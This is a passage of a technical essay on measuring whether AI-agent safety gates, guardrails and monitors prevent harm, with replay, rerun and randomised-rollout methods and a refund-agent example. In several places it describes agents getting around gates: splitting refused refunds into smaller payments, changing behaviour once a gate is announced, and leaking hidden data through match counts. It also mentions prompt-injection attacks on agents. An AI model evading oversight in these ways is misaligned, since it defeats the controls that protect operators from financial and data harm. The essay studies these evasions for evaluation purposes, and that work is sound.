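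The gate used fixed rules rather than a language model, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. The case is therefore a good warning for anyone who uses a rule-based evaluator. In a set of 220 conversations, a separate model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. It scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", because its only other categories were intent and personalisation. None of the notes affected the gate, because the developers had not connected the judge to it.

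A gate can be just as uninformative when it does flag conversations. On an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same gate failed 121 (32%), all because the agent had not responded. Correcting that rate could not have produced an estimate of how often the agent mishandled orders.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without human data, a flag rate of zero cannot put any limit on the true defect rate. This is right when the evaluator's sensitivity is unknown. If independent labels had shown a sensitivity of 71% on the same kind of defect, no flags in 100 randomly chosen conversations would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of all conversations were defective. But in their batch, the gate had caught none of the 23 defects.

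They also calculate that a gate reporting a 10% failure rate could imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. This is only a rough illustration, as they acknowledge, because they assumed the specificity and based the sensitivity on the share of recurring problems the gate caught, not the share of bad conversations it caught. The 23 defects don't give a prevalence either, since one conversation can contain several. To estimate prevalence, reviewers would have to count the defective conversations in a random sample. PPI would then return that count, because the evaluator contributes nothing to the estimate.

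### A correct total with a wrong pattern

Even when the corrected total is right, the same verdicts can give a wrong answer about where unsafe behaviour occurs. Yue and Vance (2026) show this in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, using 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. With each level deeper in a reply thread, the toxic share of comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to those of a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

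The model often flagged non-toxic comments because they addressed someone. It flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. False alarms increased with depth because people say "you" more often when they reply to someone. In a 5% sample of the articles, replacing "you" with "they" and similar words removed about two thirds of the model's distortion of the trend.

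Correcting for the model's overall error rates made the estimated trend worse. The correction divides the slope by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which undoes the flattening that random errors cause but also magnifies errors that follow the pattern under study. Here it increased the estimated rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. In simulations with 2,000 human labels, across many labellers, datasets and relationships, the correction moved the estimate further from the human answer in 56% of cases.

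High agreement with people does not rule this out. Yue and Vance calculate that, in the worst case, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it got wrong. In practice, labellers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a relationship, and Haiku's kappa was only 0.25. But among the seven language models in the study, when each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most.

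For the refund rule, the errors are bound to follow a pattern, because it never flags a refund of 500 dollars or less. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 spring episodes involved larger amounts, and that all 490 missed refunds were for 500 dollars or less:

| | Above 500 dollars | 500 dollars or less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 12.0% | 0.5% | 11.5 points |
| Flagged | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 points |
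| Corrected with overall error rates | 27.3% | −1.2% | 28.5 points |

The corrected figures average to exactly the right prevalence, 1.69%, over all 100,000 episodes, but the correction more than doubles the rate for large refunds and gives an impossible rate for small ones. A manager who relied on it would spend too much time on large refunds and ignore small ones, which account for 29% of the unsafe cases.

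The solution is to choose which items people label according to the question. Yue and Vance developed a method that samples comments with known probabilities, favouring those that affect the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's labels. The shop's question is simpler, so it could label 500 refunds above the limit and 500 at or below it. This would estimate the difference to within about 3 points and rule out both the raw estimate of 20 points and the "corrected" estimate of 28.5.

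## Can a replay show how much harm the evaluator would prevent?

The shop's spring labels suggest that the evaluator flagged about 1,200 of 1,690 unsafe refund episodes. A manager might expect a gate with the same rule to prevent those 1,200, or 71% of the harm. But the evaluator was only logging that spring, so the labels describe an agent that nothing stopped. The gate's effect on harm is a comparison between two ways of running the system:

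effect on harm = share of episodes unsafe without the gate − share unsafe with it.

Each episode happens only once, either with the gate or without it, so a log never contains both halves of the comparison.

### At most 900 of the 1,200

A correct flag can come too late to prevent harm. Suppose the labellers check when the harm occurred in the 240 unsafe flagged episodes in their sample. They find that in 60 of them, the agent had sent money the shop did not owe, such as 450 dollars for an item nobody returned, before it requested the large refund that the rule flagged. That corresponds to about 300 of the 1,200 unsafe flagged episodes overall. Stopping the agent at the flag would have limited the loss, but these episodes would still have been unsafe. A gate could therefore prevent at most 900 of the 1,690 unsafe episodes, or 53%. Because the number of missed refunds is uncertain, the true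 limit could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

The gate would also stop the 800 safe episodes that the evaluator flagged, in which the shop owed the customer the money. Under the shop's harm standard, each of these customers still unpaid after 60 days counts as a new unsafe episode. If nobody followed up on any of them, the total would fall only from 1,690 to 1,590.

Even 900 is probably too high, because the agent may split a refused refund into smaller payments, or the customer may phone the shop and get the money from a clerk. If a third of the 900 refunds still went through in ways like these, the gate would prevent 600 unsafe episodes, or 36%.

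Reviewers can look for these reactions if they have runs with and without the evaluator. *AgentGuard* (2026) tests guardrails for coding agents. Three reviewers judged how the guardrails had affected each of 300 runs, compared with the same agent without them. They counted 129 runs in which the guardrails had prevented an abnormal action. In seven runs, the guarded agent did something abnormal that the unguarded one had not done, and in 55 runs it left some harmless work undone. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

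### What the log settles

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much a log can show about a gate that was not running at the time. Their program goes through each recorded episode from the start and applies the proposed gate to the recorded inputs. It stops at the first step where the gate would have acted differently from the system that produced the log. Each episode then falls into one of three groups:

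- **Agree.** The gate never acts, so the outcome with the gate is the recorded one.
- **Stop.** The gate ends the episode. The log shows any harm up to that step, and the operator has to declare what happens after a stop.
- **Continue.** The gate refuses a call and lets the agent carry on. Nothing in the log shows what the agent would do next.

The shop's spring estimates divide up like this:

| | Episodes | Unsafe without the gate | Unsafe with the gate |
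|---|---|---|---|
| Gate never acts | 98,000 | 490 | 490 |
| Gate acts after the harm | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Gate acts before any harm | 1,700 | 900 | 0 to 1,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,690 | 790 to 2,490 |

If the gate ends the episode, the shop can narrow the range by stating what happens after a stop. The total is 790 if every stop is harmless, and 1,590 if all 800 customers who were owed money go unpaid. If the gate lets the agent retry, the whole range remains possible, including the current total of 1,690, so the shop cannot tell from the log whether the gate would reduce or increase harm.

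The log must also record when the harm happened. If the shop knew only that an episode ended badly, it could not tell the 300 late flags from the 900 timely ones. On a log of 300 command-line episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm below 6.4%. Without the timing of each harm, they could certify only a limit of 15.9%.

Any claim about what happens after a stop is an assumption that can't be checked against the log. In another of their logs, a stopping gate would have ended 372 of 1,000 episodes before any harm, and the harm rate with the gate was 3.9% in replay. If a stopped episode still led to harm later with probability p, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which exceeds 10% when p is above about 0.16.

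### Nothing else changes, and the agent does not see it coming

Using the log in this way requires two more assumptions. One is that the gate is the only change, so the model, the tools and the users behave as they did before. A shop that installs a gate and a new model in the same week breaks this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the recorded inputs from 99 episodes, it reproduced none of them, so the old log could not show how the new model would behave. Customers can also change their behavior. Fraudsters who learn that the shop refuses 700 dollars may ask for 450 next time, or they may give up. If they give up, the gate would prevent more harm than replay predicts.

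The other assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the gate. If the shop adds a sentence about the gate to the agent's instructions, the agent may start splitting refunds before the gate has refused anything. Zhao and colleagues tested such an announcement on 400 tasks. The gate stopped 181 episodes when the instructions mentioned it and 153 when they did not, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes in each condition. The extra stops show that replaying the old log would have mispredicted this agent's behavior, though any change to the instructions might have had a similar effect.

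Collecting more episodes without a gate does not show what an agent would do after a refusal. Suppose one agent gives up when the gate refuses a payment and another splits the payment into smaller ones. With no gate running, both can produce the same log. When they do, the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, but the gate would prevent far more harm with the first agent. Ray (2026) makes the general point in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, scores on recorded actions need not determine the gated system's tradeoff between safety and useful work.

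### Replay checked against live gates

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions by running the gates. In a simulated airline, where harm meant changing a booking against the written policy, 51.2% of episodes were harmful without a gate. They predicted from replay that a stopping gate would lower this rate by 4.9 percentage points, and in 1,200 live episodes the rate fell by 5.0. They had set a margin of 3 points in advance for calling the two results equivalent, which they acknowledge is loose for an effect of 5. Replay also matched live runs within that margin for two agents working at a command line.

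These matches, which the researchers call implementation checks, are reassuring about the software but do not test the hardest part of the problem, which is what happens after a stop. The agent does nothing after a stop, and the live runs used the same declared assumption that a stop causes no further harm.

Retry gates are a better test. The researchers recorded 7,200 episodes of an agent doing coding tasks with no gate, while a second language model scored the risk of each command. They considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and allow up to two retries. The stricter gate would have refused at least one command in 41% of the episodes, and the looser one in 14%. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%.

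| Share of episodes with harm | Laxer gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Counting every refusal as a stop | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Log plus reruns from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from reruns and from live runs | reject | approve |

Both ranges from the log include the 25% ceiling, so the log can't show whether either gate meets it. Treating refusals as stops would have put the laxer gate just under the ceiling, and it would have been wrongly approved, since its harm in live runs was nearly 29%.

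The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring step. To fill the gap, they restored the sandbox to the moment of each first refusal, told the agent that the gate had refused the command, and let it continue. The 3,961 reruns led to the same decision as the live runs for both gates. They took about half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would reliably reach both decisions.

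Reruns save calls only if the developer already has the log, which took more than three times as many calls as the reruns. A developer starting from nothing would have needed about half as many calls for the live test as for the log and reruns together. In all four of the researchers' comparisons of this kind, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted. These differences are within the researchers' margins, but their consistent direction suggests that reruns may understate harm a little.

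A replay has to restore everything the agent reacts to. In a related test, an agent that took over a workspace from another agent caused harm in 11.5% of runs. When tested from an empty workspace, it caused harm in 17.8% of runs, compared with about 12% when it started from a saved copy of what the first agent had left. The shop could restore its database and the conversation but not the customer, so a language model would have to play the customer whose refund the gate has just refused. The result would depend on how realistically the model complained, gave up or tried another story.

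### What an approval request would have led to

A gate can also ask a person for approval instead of refusing. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify agents' actions by how easy they are to reverse, and their gate asks for approval before actions that are hard to undo. It also treats a call that could send data out as irreversible if the agent has already read data in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed the gate on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all by the same model.

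Attackers had reached their goal in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of these. Their gate would have requested approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18. On 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

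All 11 of the additional attacks covered, for only nine more requests, depend on treating a web page request as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web page requests as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18 attacks.

Waghmare and Sufi also say that these counts "are not intervention outcomes". Their replay keeps counting requests in the recorded run after the first one, although a refusal might have changed everything that followed. It does not show whether the person would have refused the attacker's action or approved it without looking. It also leaves uncertain how much useful work would get done, because only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. Success in the other 85% would depend on how quickly and sensibly somebody responded.

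In Zhao and colleagues' terms, an episode with an approval request belongs in the "continue" group. The replay is good evidence of where the gate would request approval and how often it would first interrupt a run, which helps in planning staff time. To estimate how many attacks the gate would prevent, the researchers would have to run the agents with the gate in place and people answering its requests.

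### A live comparison with and without enforcement

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, did run agents both ways. Their system sits between an agent and its tools. It can refuse a call, narrow a query, or remove protected data from a response before it reaches the agent. They tested it on simulated versions of two business products, Jira and ServiceNow, and gave every run a fresh copy of the same records.

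The main comparison had two arms. In the first, the agent's instructions included six rules about handling data. The second used the same instructions and added the enforcement system. Four language models attempted 71 tasks three times in each arm. Including further arms for secondary questions, the experiment had 3,621 planned runs.

| | Instructions only | Instructions and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
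| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work done safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A security failure meant that protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. A language model judged the other two outcomes, and no human reviewed its judgments.

Many of the tasks were variations on one another, so the researchers analysed the results by group of related tasks (35 in all) rather than by run. When every group counted equally, enforcement reduced security failures by 41.2 points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). This is smaller than the 57.4-point gap in the table because the groups differed in size. No group did worse on security with enforcement. Counting unfinished runs in the least favourable way would lower the estimate to 33.8 points.

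A secondary arm shows how much the timing of an intervention matters. A language model reviewed the agent's messages and could replace them, but only after the tools had returned their data. With one of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the security failure rate was 61.9% with instructions only, 58.6% with the reviewer added, and 0% with enforcement. The agent had usually seen the protected data before the reviewer read its message.

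The experiment is strong evidence that enforcement changed what these agents did, but weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Millstone and colleagues point out that their tasks concentrate on cases where the policy should act, so the results do not give intervention rates for ordinary traffic. They expected only 5 of the 71 tasks to pass through unchanged. The judge found that agents with enforcement fulfilled 90% of attempts at those five tasks, 72% at the 54 where the system altered the request or the response, and none at the 12 where it refused or held the call.

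These shares combine to give the 60.9% in the table, and a different mix of tasks would give a different total. If 95% of a company's tasks passed unchanged and 5% involved altered data, the same shares would give 89%. But five tasks are far too few for a reliable forecast.

### Silent running and randomised rollout

Before turning on a gate, the shop can run its evaluator beside the live system without letting it block anything, as in AWS's LOG_ONLY mode. Developers often call this shadow mode. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that introduces new controls this way on real traffic.

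Silent running can expose false alarms that written test cases miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a deployed agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first silent run, a rule against repeated text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the program then raised no flags for 26 days. This is good evidence that the false alarm was gone, but it also means that an active gate would have changed nothing in that time and so would not have prevented any harm.

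Silent running has the same gap as replay for estimating the evaluator's effect, because the agent is never refused. However, it does test the evaluator on the data available at that moment, such as the approvals database before anyone corrects it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this passive mode with A/B testing, in which some users or cases go through the new system. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an intermediate step, a limited rollout in which the gate takes effect for part of the traffic.

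A limited rollout measures the gate's effect properly only if the shop chooses at random where the gate is active. If the shop started with its most trusted customers, it would see little harm among them whether or not the gate worked.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | How often and when the gate would act; harm with a stopping gate, given an assumption about stops | What happens after a refusal |
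| Reruns from saved states | What the agent does after a refusal | What real people do; anything the saved state leaves out |
| Silent running | How often the gate would act on current traffic; faults in live operation | What happens after a refusal |
| Randomised rollout | Average effect on harm and useful work during the trial | Which individual harms the gate prevented; how people adapt later |

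The shop should randomise customers rather than episodes, because otherwise a customer whose refund the gate refuses could open a new chat and reach the agent without the gate. The analysis must then use the customer as its unit, for the same reason that Millstone and colleagues used groups of tasks. A fraud ring with accounts in both arms could still learn from a refusal in one and adjust its requests in the other.

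Unsafe refunds are rare, so a simple trial needs many labels. If the gate lowered the unsafe share from 1.69% to 0.79%, the shop would need about 2,400 labelled episodes in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the reduction were half as large, the shop would need about 11,000 in each arm.

The shop can avoid most of this work by running the evaluator silently in the arm without the gate. If the agent does not anticipate the gate, it works under the same conditions in both arms until the first flag, so the flagged episodes in the two arms are comparable. Without the gate, about 60% of them should be unsafe. With the gate, about 15% would be unsafe if every stop were harmless, or 55% if no wrongly stopped customer ever got paid. Labelling 200 flagged episodes from each arm would take about 20 hours at three minutes per episode. It would estimate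 the difference to within about 8 to 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some customers had several flagged episodes.

The labellers would have to look at everything the shop paid on the order over the next 60 days, not only at the flagged conversation. They should work from a summary of what the shop owed and what the customer received, because seeing the refusal would reveal which arm they were labelling.

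### Labels of harm, with and without the gate

Randomisation makes the two arms comparable, but it does not correct a poor measure of harm. In the command-line experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a program identified harm by checking for violations of four written rules, such as one against using the network. They note that some commands can escape these checks. Their reruns closely matched the live runs, which shows that they could predict the program's count, but that count may differ from the damage a person would find.

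A measure based on rules can also miss harm that shifts to a form the rules don't check. In one run with enforcement, Millstone and colleagues saw an agent search on hidden email addresses and report how many records matched each name, which revealed part of the hidden information. The automatic measure recorded no failure because no protected value had appeared, but one of their two model judges counted this as a disclosure of protected information.

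For the shop's gate, independent labels matter most in the flagged episodes, where the gate can change the outcome. The labellers should record when harm occurred, what happened after a refusal, and whether customers eventually got the money they were owed. The gate doesn't change the outcome of unflagged episodes, so counting the harms it averts doesn't require labels on them. Those labels are still needed to express the count as a share of all harm, since the 490 missed refunds are part of the 1,690.

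If the shop used its own rule to measure harm, and the agent responded to every refusal by splitting the payment, the shop would report that the gate had prevented all the harm but would still lose the same amount of money.
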